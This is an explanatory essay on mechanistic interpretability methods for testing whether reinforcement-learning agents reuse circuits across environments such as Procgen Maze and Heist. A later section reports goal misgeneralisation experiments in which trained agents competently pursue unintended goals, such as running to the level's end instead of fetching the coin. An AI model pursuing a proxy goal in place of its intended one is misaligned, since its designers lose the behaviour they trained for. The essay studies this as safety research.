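# Whether the same causal circuits recur when a reinforcement-learning agent changes environment, and how to test it

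## What a circuit in an agent is, and what it means for one to recur

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a neural network, called an agent, to act in a world, called its environment. The agent receives an observation of the environment, such as the pixels of a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and sometimes gives a reward, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent's rule for turning observations into actions is its policy. Each environment has its own observations, rules and rewards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to find which parts of a network produce a particular behaviour. They call a small set of such parts, together with the connections between them, a circuit. An agent that does well in two environments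 may use the same circuit in both or a separate circuit in each.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes the interaction between agent and environment as a loop of four steps. The state of the world depends on its previous state and the agent's last action. The observation depends on the state of the world. The agent's memory depends on its previous memory and the new observation. The next action depends on the memory. Circuits operate in the last two steps, after the agent receives an observation and before it acts.

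### A maze and a game of locks

Maze and Heist are a convenient pair of environments from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games for training and testing agents. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes both. In Maze, the player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right to reach the only piece of cheese. A program randomly generates the mazes, which range in size from 3×3 to 25×25. Heist uses the same algorithm to lay out its walls, but the prize is a gem behind a network of coloured locks. To open a lock, the player must first pick up the key of the same colour. Each generated layout is a level. Maze and Heist are separate environments because they differ in what the player has to do as well as in where the walls are.

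Suppose a developer trains one network on both games and freezes its weights. In Maze, the agent walks to the cheese, and in Heist, it walks to a key, then a lock, then the gem. Does it use the same machinery to find its way in both games?

The Maze half of this example is based on experiments by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They analyzed a network with 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image). The network was trained only on Maze, so the Heist half is hypothetical.

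Agents can behave the same way for different reasons, so watching an agent play isn't enough to tell whether a circuit recurs. Déletang and colleagues trained two agents to fetch a reward pill from one end of a T-shaped corridor. In agent A's training, the floor type always indicated which side the pill was on, while agent B saw every combination of floor and side. In corridors where floor and pill agreed, both agents went to a left-hand pill with probability 0.996. When the experimenters moved the pill independently of the floor, agent A's probability fell to 0.536, close to chance, while agent B's stayed at 0.996. A single agent could likewise perform equally well in two games by relying on different cues in each, and finding out requires intervening on its internals as well as its environment.

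### Finding a circuit

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, the diagram of what feeds into what. The nodes are components, and the edges carry information between them. Researchers choose the size of a component, which can be a single weight, a neuron, a channel (a grid of neurons that apply one filter at different places in the image) or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the input). Some researchers instead use features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons.

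Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the maze network with 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 numbers. By eye, they found eleven channels whose activity peaked where the cheese was. These channels were only a candidate for part of a cheese-finding circuit, since a network can hold information that it never uses. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) makes the same distinction for networks that plan delivery routes: reading information out of a network's activity shows that the information is present, but only an intervention shows that the network relies on it.

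The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution and leaves the rest of the network running. Later layers still take that component's output as input, so the researcher has to replace it with something. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, its value on some other input (resample ablation), or a constant chosen by a learning procedure (optimal ablation). The choice affects what the experiment tests. Zero may be a value the component never takes in normal play, so the agent may fail because the later layers receive an abnormal input, rather than because they lack the information the component carried. Resampling avoids this problem but requires suitable pairs of inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates a circuit only together with a stated rule for replacing everything outside it.

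Activation patching is more informative, because it swaps one piece of information for another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) breaks it into three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the network from observation to output. At a fork in the maze, they would go like this:

1. Run the agent on a level with the cheese down the left-hand corridor. It turns left.
2. Run it on a level with the same walls and the cheese down the right-hand corridor. Store the activity of the eleven channels.
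3. Run it on the left-hand level again, but overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values. The later layers then compute as usual.

If the agent now turns right, the channels carried the position of the cheese to the decision. The two levels should differ only in the cheese's position. If the walls differ too, the researcher has swapped two pieces of information at once and cannot tell which one made the agent turn. *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series for newcomers to the field, similarly recommends in its post on reinforcement learning starting with two inputs that are mostly similar but lead to importantly different actions.

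Mini and colleagues ran a version of this test on 200 mazes. When they replaced the channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the donor maze had its cheese in the same place, the action changed in 11%. This difference is evidence that the channels matter mainly through the cheese's position, though the 11% suggests they also carry a little other information. In another experiment, the researchers set a single number in one channel to a large positive value, and the agent often walked to the matching spot in the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better, which suggests that parts of the network outside these eleven channels also track the cheese.

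### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything else is removed. Barez and colleagues score both using a measure of performance M, which could be the share of levels in which the agent reaches the cheese. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of M with the circuit ablated to M for the intact network. Sufficiency is the ratio of M with everything outside the circuit ablated to M for the intact network.

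Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so a necessity score means little without a control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a study of language models, Li and Subramani (2026) compare the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of components outside it, matched in number and type. Only the damage beyond that caused by ablating the random set counts as evidence that the circuit is necessary.

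Specificity is the degree to which damaging the circuit harms the target behaviour more than other behaviours. Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablating the eleven channels lowered the agent's cheese-finding score by 40 points and its score on a control skill, such as avoiding walls, by 10 points, specificity would be 40/50, or 0.8. Specificity is important for judging recurrence because some components, the generic core, are needed for almost anything the agent does. The layers that turn pixels into walls and corridors belong to this core. They are necessary in both Maze and Heist, and would be in nearly any game with walls, so finding them in both games is unsurprising.

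Tests of necessity and patching can give different results when a network holds the same information in several places. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised network with two or more carriers of one signal. Patching any single carrier can flip the decision, while ablating any single carrier does not. In the paper's worked case, the decision flips after a shift of 1, but each ablation produces a shift of only one half. The maze network's representation of the cheese is redundant in roughly this sense, so an experimenter who ablated one channel at a time might conclude that none of them mattered in Maze or in any other environment.

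### The recovery formula

The plain sufficiency ratio has a flaw. An agent that moves without using the screen at all will still stumble on the cheese now and then, particularly in a small maze, and the ratio credits the circuit with that luck. The usual repair is to subtract the floor from both sides:

R = (M_circuit − M_ablated) / (M_full − M_ablated)

M_circuit is performance with only the circuit intact and every other component ablated, M_full is the performance of the whole agent, and M_ablated is performance with every component ablated. R, the recovery, is the share of the gap between M_ablated and M_full that the circuit covers by itself. If the whole agent reaches the cheese in 90% of levels, the fully ablated agent in 30% and the circuit in 75%, then R is 45/60, or 0.75, whereas dividing M_circuit by M_full would give 0.83. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the same formula,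 which they call faithfulness, in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that search for circuits in language models. Their M is the difference between the network's scores for two competing answers, which for an agent corresponds to the difference between its scores for "left" and "right" at a fork. A researcher can also use the total reward over an episode, which is closer to what people care about but harder to interpret, because one wrong turn changes every later screen.

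The whole network, taken as its own circuit, has an R of exactly 1, so a high R is impressive only for a small circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure R at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network up to all of it, and take the area under the curve. R can also go above 1 or below 0, for instance when the circuit does better without the rest of the network than with it. Its value depends on how the experimenter ablates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes of method often shifted the scores of known language-model circuits significantly. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

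A circuit can recur in a new environment only if the agent has some competence there for the circuit to explain. To test the Maze circuit in Heist, the experimenter has to measure all three quantities again in Heist. If the agent plays Heist badly, M_full is barely above M_ablated, so the denominator of R is close to zero and R can take almost any value.

### Which agent, and which change

People who say that circuits recur may have any of three situations in mind.

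An agent may face new levels of a game it knows. For example, *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) trains its Maze and Heist players on 200 generated levels each, and a circuit found on those levels may or may not explain what a player does on a new one. An agent may also face a different environment, such as when it moves from Maze to Heist. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) comes close to this case. It trains a single agent to steer towards several species of sea life, with an input that specifies the current target, and the researchers search the agent's frozen weights for the subset that serves each target. In both situations the weights stay fixed, so "the same component" means the same part of the network, such as channel 55 in both Maze and Heist.

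When two agents are trained separately, channel 55 of one network has no special relation to channel 55 of the other, so a researcher has to decide what would count as a match before looking for one. The universality hypothesis is that separately trained networks develop similar internals if their tasks are similar. Evidence for it makes reuse inside one agent somewhat more plausible but cannot establish it, because two agents could each contain the same pair of circuits, one used only for mazes and the other only for locks.

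### How much "the same" claims

Even for one agent with fixed weights, a claim of recurrence can be weak or strong.

The weakest form of recurrence is that the same components are active in both environments, as when the eleven channels are active in both Maze and Heist. This is easy to check but shows little, since a component can be active without affecting the agent's action.

A stronger claim is that the agent needs the same components in both environments, so that ablating the eleven channels stops it from finding the cheese or the gem. This claim is stronger because components can recur without being needed. In the language models that Li and Subramani tested, the components selected for a Boolean logic task recurred from one example to the next, but ablating them did little more harm than ablating a random set. Even shared need does not show a shared mechanism, since different mechanisms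 can depend on the same general-purpose component. Across their six tasks, under one of their two methods for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and larger blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit.

The strongest claim is that the same components carry the same information to the same effect. Patching can test this. The experimenter records the eleven channels in a Maze level with the cheese at the bottom left, writes those values into a run of Heist, and watches whether the agent heads for the bottom left. A positive result would be strong evidence for the claim, but a negative result would be weaker evidence against it, because activity from one setting can be incompatible with the rest of the network's state in another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this problem among the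 limits of patching.

Heist also shows that "the same information" is ambiguous. In Maze, the cheese is both the next thing to reach and the final prize. In Heist, the next thing to reach is often a key, while the prize is the gem. Channels that marked the key, then the lock, then the gem would be tracking the current target, while channels that marked the gem throughout would be tracking the prize. Either could reasonably count as the circuit found in Maze, and no experiment in Maze alone could determine which one it was.

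If agents reuse circuits, the channels that track the cheese in Maze will also track a target in Heist, and patching them will redirect the agent in both games. If agents build separate mechanisms, ablating those channels will severely impair the agent's play in Maze but leave most of its play in Heist intact, because other components handle keys and locks. If current methods cannot yet distinguish these possibilities, the circuits found for the two games will overlap heavily in either case, because both include the generic core, and the amount of overlap will change with the data, features and ablation method.

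## The view that agents reuse circuits across environments

The argument for reuse starts with the network's fixed number of weights, because weights that work only in Maze cannot help in Heist. The two games use the same algorithm to lay out walls, so a circuit that works out which corridors connect would be useful in both. If training has already produced such a circuit for Maze, a small change that makes it find routes to a key will earn reward sooner than learning a second route-finding circuit from scratch.

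Two arguments support this view, and they lead to different predictions. If networks share circuits because they lack room for separate ones, larger networks should share less. If they share circuits because their tasks require the same computation, network size should matter little, and tasks that require different computations should share little beyond the generic core.

People who expect reuse can also cite the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues speculatively proposed in their 2020 essay *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The hypothesis covers different tasks as well as separately trained networks, but analogous circuits can be separate copies rather than one shared circuit, so it makes reuse more plausible without establishing it.

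### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem that looks like much stronger support. They consider an agent that makes one decision in a world of variables that affect one another. Its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, depends on the decision and some of the variables. A causal model of this world is a graph showing which variables directly affect which, together with the probabilities for each link. An experimenter can shift the world by intervening on a variable, for example by fixing its value or moving an object a set distance, or by mixing interventions, applying each with some probability. The agent receives a description of the shift along with its usual observations. Its regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy in the shifted world.

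If the agent is optimal under every such mixture, its choices alone determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, for almost all tasks of this kind. If its regret never exceeds δ, its choices determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret policies under these shifts.

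It may seem odd that choices could reveal so much. A simplified version of the paper's worked example shows how they do. Suppose the agent picks door 0 or door 1, and two hidden switches, X and Y, determine which door pays more. With X fixed at 0, door 0 pays 1 more than door 1 if Y is 0, and 1 less if Y is 1. The experimenter wants to know P, the probability that Y is 0 when X is fixed at 0. Door 0's expected advantage is P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1, but the agent's choice gives only the sign of that number. So the experimenter applies this intervention with probability q, and otherwise fixes X at 0 and Y at 1, which gives door 0 an advantage of exactly −1. An optimal agent is indifferent between the doors when

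q(2P − 1) − (1 − q) = 0, or q = 1/(2P).

If the agent switches doors at q = 0.625, P must be 0.8. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with X fixed at 1. If the probability changes, X affects Y.

In the theorem's procedure, the experimenter computes a causal model from the agent's choices, without examining the agent's internals. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a robust agent has one causal model inside it that it uses in every environment. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and they note that their assumptions specify which policy the agent returns in each shifted world but not how it generates that policy.

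Suppose two agents always make the same choices. One computes them all from a single internal model, while the other has a separate circuit for each kind of shift and uses the description of the shift to select one. The experimenter would recover the same causal model from both, even though circuits recur only in the first. A finite network can't hold a separate circuit for each of infinitely many mixtures, so it must share something. But this follows from the economy argument, and the theorem doesn't show where the sharing happens or how much there is.

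The theorem also doesn't cover the move from Maze to Heist. It applies to shifts within a fixed set of variables and a fixed utility, whereas Heist adds keys and locks and rewards a different object. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change anything that later affects the utility. This excludes most reinforcement learning. In Maze, for example, every step the mouse takes changes its distance from the cheese. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title claims that the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when the decision does affect the world. Everitt and Richens also continued this work with two colleagues in *General agents contain world models* (2025). But a proof that starts from the agent's choices won't show which circuits produce those choices, even if it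 is extended to more tasks.

Richens and Everitt cite an experiment on the internals of a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed to match. Evidence for reuse has to come from similar interventions in a network that does several tasks.

### One navigator and several targets

In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues studied whether an agent that learns several related tasks stores common knowledge or learns each task separately. Their agents use a Q-network, which estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. The network receives an observation and a context vector with one entry per target, set to 1 for the current target and 0 for the others.

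The researchers developed their method in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent sees only part of the grid and must collect objects of a specified colour (red, blue, purple or grey). They then applied it to the underwater task in the HoloOcean simulator, where coloured squares represent species such as crabs, shells and octopuses.

They found each task's subset of weights in three steps:

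1. They froze the weights and gave each weight wᵢ an adjustable number lᵢ. A sigmoid function σ turns lᵢ into a value between 0 and 1. If σ(lᵢ) is above 0.5, the weight stays, and otherwise it becomes zero.
2. They sampled states, set the context to the task in question, and compared the masked network's estimates with those of the full network.
3. They adjusted the lᵢ by gradient descent to reduce a loss with two terms:

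L = E[(Q(s,a) − Q_masked(s,a))²] + λ Σ σ(lᵢ)

The first term penalises any change in the estimated value of action a in state s, and the second penalises keeping weights. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Since a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, the researchers used the hard mask to compute the network's output and the smooth σ(lᵢ) to compute the gradients. This gave them one subnetwork per task, and they counted how many weights the subnetworks shared.

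| | MiniGrid | HoloOcean |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that pruning removed | 12.82% | 33.37% |
| Surviving weights common to every task | 96.84% | 98.23% |
| Surviving weights specific to one task | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Task-specific weights attached to context inputs | 81.25% | 85.46% |

At face value, the agent has one general mechanism for navigating and a small switch that selects the target. Liu and colleagues interpret the result in roughly this way. They argue that the common weights must hold knowledge the tasks share, because the sparsity penalty would have removed redundant weights.

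The finding about context inputs is less informative than it looks. When the target is a shell, the "crab" entry of the context vector is 0, so the weights leading from that entry contribute nothing to the output. The shell mask can drop these weights without changing any estimate, and the sparsity penalty favors dropping them. Any of them that the crab task uses will therefore be classed as task-specific, regardless of the rest of the network. Excluding context weights, the task-specific share falls to about 0.3% of surviving weights in MiniGrid and 0.2% in HoloOcean.

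The common share is also hard to interpret by itself, because masks that retain most of a network will overlap heavily even by chance. A larger penalty λ would have produced smaller subnetworks, which might have had less in common.

Liu and colleagues also tested each subnetwork with all other weights set to zero. In MiniGrid, the red and purple subnetworks did almost as well as the full network on their own tasks, while the blue one was weaker and less consistent. Most did worse on other tasks than on their own. This difference may reflect specialisation, but the context weights could also account for much of it. The red subnetwork has probably lost the weights that signal a blue target, so it may fail to collect blue objects even if it can still navigate to them.

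The HoloOcean figure of 98.23% is the weakest evidence of reuse. The full network had converged on a poor policy that performed about equally on every target, and an agent that behaves much the same way whatever its target will naturally use much the same weights.

Even the MiniGrid result concerns a smaller change than the one from Maze to Heist, because the tasks differ only in the target object and the world and its rules stay the same. The study covers two simulators but used a different network in each, so it can't show that any circuit recurs between them. Each of the two percentages describes changes of target within one setting. The study is useful evidence that an agent can keep most of its machinery when its goal changes. To establish what that machinery does, someone would have to damage or patch specific parts of it, and Liu and colleagues leave even the random removal of context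 weights to future work.

### Shared dynamics across 15 tasks

Much better evidence that shared computation leads to shared mechanisms comes from networks that never learned from reward. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks, in which activity at each moment depends on activity at the moment before. Each network learned 15 short tasks of a kind common in neuroscience. Typically, the network receives a direction on a circle and must respond in the same direction (a "pro" task) or the opposite one (an "anti" task), sometimes after a delay. An input with one entry per task specifies which task to perform. Training was supervised, so the researchers supplied the correct output throughout, and the network's responses did not affect its later inputs.

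Driscoll and colleagues looked for dynamical motifs, which are patterns of activity over time that carry out a particular computation. For example, the networks remembered a direction using a ring of stable states, one for each direction. Activity settled at one point on the ring and stayed there until the network responded.

To test whether two tasks used the same motif, the researchers gradually changed the rule input from one task's value to the other's and located the fixed points, the states at which activity stops changing, along the way. They counted the motif as shared if the fixed points moved smoothly, as they did for two tasks that required sorting directions into categories. They did not count it as shared between DelayAnti (an anti task with a delayed response) and ReactPro (a pro task with an immediate one), because the relevant fixed point jumped partway through. A jump is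 weaker evidence than a smooth path, since a different series of intermediate inputs might have connected the two points.

Then they set groups of units to zero. Silencing one group harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another disrupted the anti version of a memory task and left the fixed points of the pro version almost unchanged. This is the pattern we would expect if tasks reuse components, because damaging a component would then harm several tasks that need the same computation and spare the others.

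An experiment with a held-out task provides even stronger evidence. The researchers trained a network on every task except MemoryAnti, which requires remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one. They then froze the network and trained only the weights from the new task's rule input. The network learned MemoryAnti quickly, and it learned about as quickly when it had first been trained on just two tasks, DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which between them supply the "opposite direction" and memory motifs. Networks without the "opposite direction" motif learned much more slowly or failed. This approach helped less with tasks that required an unusual computation. For instance, on the two tasks that required judging whether successive stimuli matched, the frozen networks never performed as well as networks that could adjust all their weights.

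These experiments also help separate the two economy arguments. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times larger and removed the noise from their inputs and units. To their surprise, the networks still shared motifs. Limited capacity therefore can't be the main reason these networks share motifs, while similarity between tasks predicts the sharing well.

The result is more striking because sharing mechanisms can hinder learning. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) examines moments in training when a recurrent network's dynamics suddenly reorganise. Near such moments, one direction of change can dominate learning, so that an update that helps one subtask slows or reverses progress on another. A large network could in principle avoid this by keeping its mechanisms separate, but the networks Driscoll and colleagues trained shared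 them.

How far this carries over to game-playing agents depends on the games. The 15 tasks combine a few subtasks in different ways and share the same input and output format. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that this modular design made the networks modular. Maze and Heist both involve walls and route-finding, but nobody designed them around a shared set of subtasks.

Whether a comparison detects reuse also depends on which components it compares. In networks whose units could take only positive values, each motif occupied its own cluster of units. In networks whose units could also go negative, similar clusters existed but didn't line up with individual units, so a unit-by-unit comparison could miss the reuse entirely.

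### The same activity with different causes

Much of the evidence for shared motifs comes from the network's activity, meaning how its state changes during a task. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (Hazelden, 2026) uses a toy example to show why this evidence can mislead. Two networks each have two units, x and y. At each step, x is multiplied by a and y by b. In one of the networks, x also receives c times the old value of y. If y starts at zero, it stays at zero, so the extra connection carries nothing and both networks produce identical activity.

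Now nudge y by 1. In the network without the connection, x doesn't respond. In the other, x has changed after k steps by

c(aᵏ − bᵏ)/(a − b).

With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and c = 1, x has risen by 1 after one step and by 1.4 after two. No recording of the undisturbed networks could reveal this difference. The two networks also have the same eigenvalues (a and b), so a standard test of how quickly disturbances grow or fade wouldn't reveal it either. Similarly, a group of channels inside one agent could show matching activity in Maze and Heist but influence the action in only one of them.

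Hazelden's remedy is to map the effects of small nudges directly. For each task, he computes the Green's operator, a large matrix that gives the effect of a small change in any unit at any time on every unit at every later time. The block that links time s to time t is the product of the one-step effects in between:

P(t,s) = J(t−1) J(t−2) … J(s)

where J(t) gives the effect of a small change at time t on the state one step later. Two tasks with similar matrices pass disturbances along in similar ways, which is closer to the causal meaning of reuse than similar activity is.

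Hazelden applied this to a 256-unit network that had learned the same family of 15 tasks, and checked whether similar matrices picked out the pairs of task stages that earlier work had assigned to the same motif. He measured this with the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. The Green's operator scored 0.932 over 1,106 pairs, but it still scored about 0.81 when he shuffled the motif labels among stages of the same type. Much of the apparent agreement therefore reflects the timing of the tasks (stimulus stages resemble other stimulus stages), and the evidence for reuse is the gap between 0.81 and 0.932.

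In a comparison with equal amounts of data, the Green's operator scored 0.920. The activity-based measure that Driscoll and colleagues used, which records how much each unit varies during each stage of each task, scored 0.941. Activity therefore predicted the known motifs well in this network, although activity and causal routing can differ in principle. The comparison may favor the activity-based measure, because the motif labels come from research that relied on it.

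The two methods seem to give different results on the category tasks, which were among Driscoll and colleagues' clearest examples of sharing. Hazelden found that the matching and non-matching versions can amplify disturbances by nearly the same amounts but send them in substantially different directions. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because he used a different network and reports that the organisation of tasks varies from model to model. But it suggests that two tasks can share a memory without sharing everything the memory feeds into. Hazelden's method describes only small disturbances, which limits its use for agents because ablating a circuit is a large disturbance.

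### Features that serve many tasks in a language model

Language models provide more indirect evidence, this time from networks that did learn from reward. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on about 47,000 mathematics problems, rewarding them only for correct final answers. The models also improved on most of the researchers' tests of science, medicine and common sense. Shi and colleagues asked whether one set of features caused the improvement across subjects.

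They used a sparse crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes the activity of several models with a single list of features. Reinforcement learning added few new features and mostly adjusted ones the original model already had. Copies of the models trained to imitate worked solutions to the same problems acquired many new features. This fits the idea that reward tends to strengthen existing mechanisms before it builds new ones.

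To find the features behind the improvement, the researchers took five tests and selected the questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right. For each test, they averaged the difference in each feature's activity between the two models and kept the features that scored above 20% of the highest score. Fifty features passed in all five tests for the smaller model, and 16 for the larger one. Requiring a feature to pass every test guarantees that the final set looks general, so the interventions matter more than the number of features.

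When Shi and colleagues set these features to zero in the trained models, the models lost between 14% and 46% of the selected questions, depending on the test. When they set the features to a high fixed value in the original models, those models gained between 12.5% and 56%. The features also affected performance on two tests that were not used to select them. With the features set to zero, both trained models lost about 24% on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and they lost 18% and 12% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

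The held-out tests are a strength, but the scoring makes all of these numbers hard to interpret. Every selected question was one that the trained model answered correctly and the original model answered incorrectly, so the intervention could only lower the trained model's score and raise the original model's, whatever the features do. On OpenBookQA, which offers four possible answers, random guessing would get about a quarter of the selected questions right. Amplifying the features gained the smaller model 36% there, more than guessing would, and the larger model 12.5%, which is less.

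Shi and colleagues don't report what happens when they zero or amplify an equal number of randomly chosen features. Without that control, the results are consistent with a set of features that carries general reasoning ability, but also with a generic core that the models need to answer any question. Several of the tests are multiple-choice, so the features might, for example, help a model settle on one of the listed options. A test of specificity on a skill unrelated to answering questions would also help distinguish these explanations.

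## The view that agents build separate mechanisms for separate environments

Reward depends only on what an agent does, so a network that collects the cheese in Maze and the gem in Heist earns the same reward whether it uses one shared route-finder or two separate ones. Training also works in small steps, each strengthening whatever succeeded in the levels just played. A rule such as "when there are locks on the screen, head for the nearest key" can earn reward in Heist even if it is never useful in Maze. After enough steps, an agent could have many local rules of this kind, with the screen determining which are active.

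Separate mechanisms would also avoid the interference that Hazelden and Shea-Brown describe, in which an update that helps one task harms another. A network with spare capacity would lose little from building them.

### Shard theory

The researchers who studied the maze network had one such theory in mind, shard theory. It holds that a trained agent has several goals, or shards, each active in certain contexts. Its proponents think this describes agents better than a single fixed objective does. Each shard consists of smaller circuits, called subshards, which an experimenter can activate or change separately. The theory also claims that an agent's history of rewards predicts which goals it will form and when they will be active. The maze network's behavior should therefore depend on whether the cheese is near the top-right corner, where the agent found it during training.

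One member of the team thought they had found shards, and pointed out that changing different channels had different effects. That researcher had not yet worked out how much credit the theory deserved for the results.

Shard theory is compatible with a lot of reuse, though. A shard that seeks cheese and a shard that heads for the corner could both use the same circuit to work out which corridors connect. Under the theory, different goals are active in different contexts, but they may or may not have separate machinery for reaching their targets. Shard theory implies separate mechanisms only if shards also share few subshards.

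### When the goal moves

Training can also leave it unclear which goal an agent has learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent performs competently in unfamiliar conditions but pursues an unintended goal.

Researchers demonstrated this in 2021 with modified Procgen games. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right of the level. An agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs to the right would behave identically in these levels. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they randomised the coin's position in 2% of the training levels, the agent failed this way about a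 third as often.

Experiments in mazes gave similar results. An agent that had always found the cheese in the top-right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent, which had learned to find a yellow gem, nearly always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

The researchers also adapted Heist into a game of keys and chests, where the agent earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in its inventory display.

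These failures support the view's premise that reward doesn't determine which rule an agent learns, but not its conclusion that agents build separate mechanisms for separate environments. The CoinRun agent ran to the right both before and after the coin was moved. Its score fell because the environment changed, while its behaviour stayed much the same. The simplest explanation is that the agent used one mechanism in both versions of the game.

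An agent may use the same circuit in two environments even when it behaves differently in them. Suppose its early layers mark one square of the screen as the target, and a later circuit finds a route to that square. If the early layers mark the cheese in Maze and the nearest key in Heist, the agent will behave differently in the two games while using the same route-finder. It still needs something specific to each game to choose the target, so both views predict some environment-specific components. They differ on whether the route-finder is one of them, and finding one component that matters in only one game doesn't settle that.

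### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young studied how an agent's earlier goals affect its behaviour in unfamiliar environments. Their agents moved through randomly generated 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained 96 copies of them on a second goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

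The researchers tested all 108 agents in 276 environments, one for every possible pair of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first.

For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores predicted which object the agent would choose. Each object kept the same score whatever else was in the maze. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. If the agents had a separate rule for each situation, there would be no particular reason for their choices to fit a single scale. This is mild evidence against strongly context-dependent goals, but the test systematically varied only one kind of context, the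 second object.

Goals from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. If the agent had instead trained first on a different red object, training on the red cross strengthened its preference for red, and it pursued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. They describe each agent by just ten numbers, w, although its network has 4.8 million weights. An object's value, v, depends on its colour and shape, and the agent reaches a lone object with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training on a goal pushes the goal's value towards a target of 1/τ, where τ is a constant fitted to the data. If training runs to completion, the new numbers are

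w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

where φ marks which colour and shape the goal has, and v = φ·Sw is its value before training. The matrix S allows the agent to learn some features faster than others, and allows training on one feature to affect another.

A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose that the agent learns all features equally fast, that they don't affect one another, that they start at 0 and that the target value is 1. Training then divides whatever value the goal still lacks equally between its colour and its shape:

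| Training history | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the first stage uses a blue diamond, blue and diamond keep their values in the second stage, which involves neither. If the first stage uses a red diamond instead, a red cross already has half the value it needs when the second stage begins. Red and cross then gain only 0.25 each, which leaves cross at half the value it would have had without the first stage.

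Brown and Young fitted the full model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting second object. Its average error (KL divergence, where 0 is perfect) was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a model that gave every outcome equal probability. A version that considered only the last training goal had an error of 0.204, so earlier goals matter. Their order seems to matter much less, because a version that treated the two stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153.

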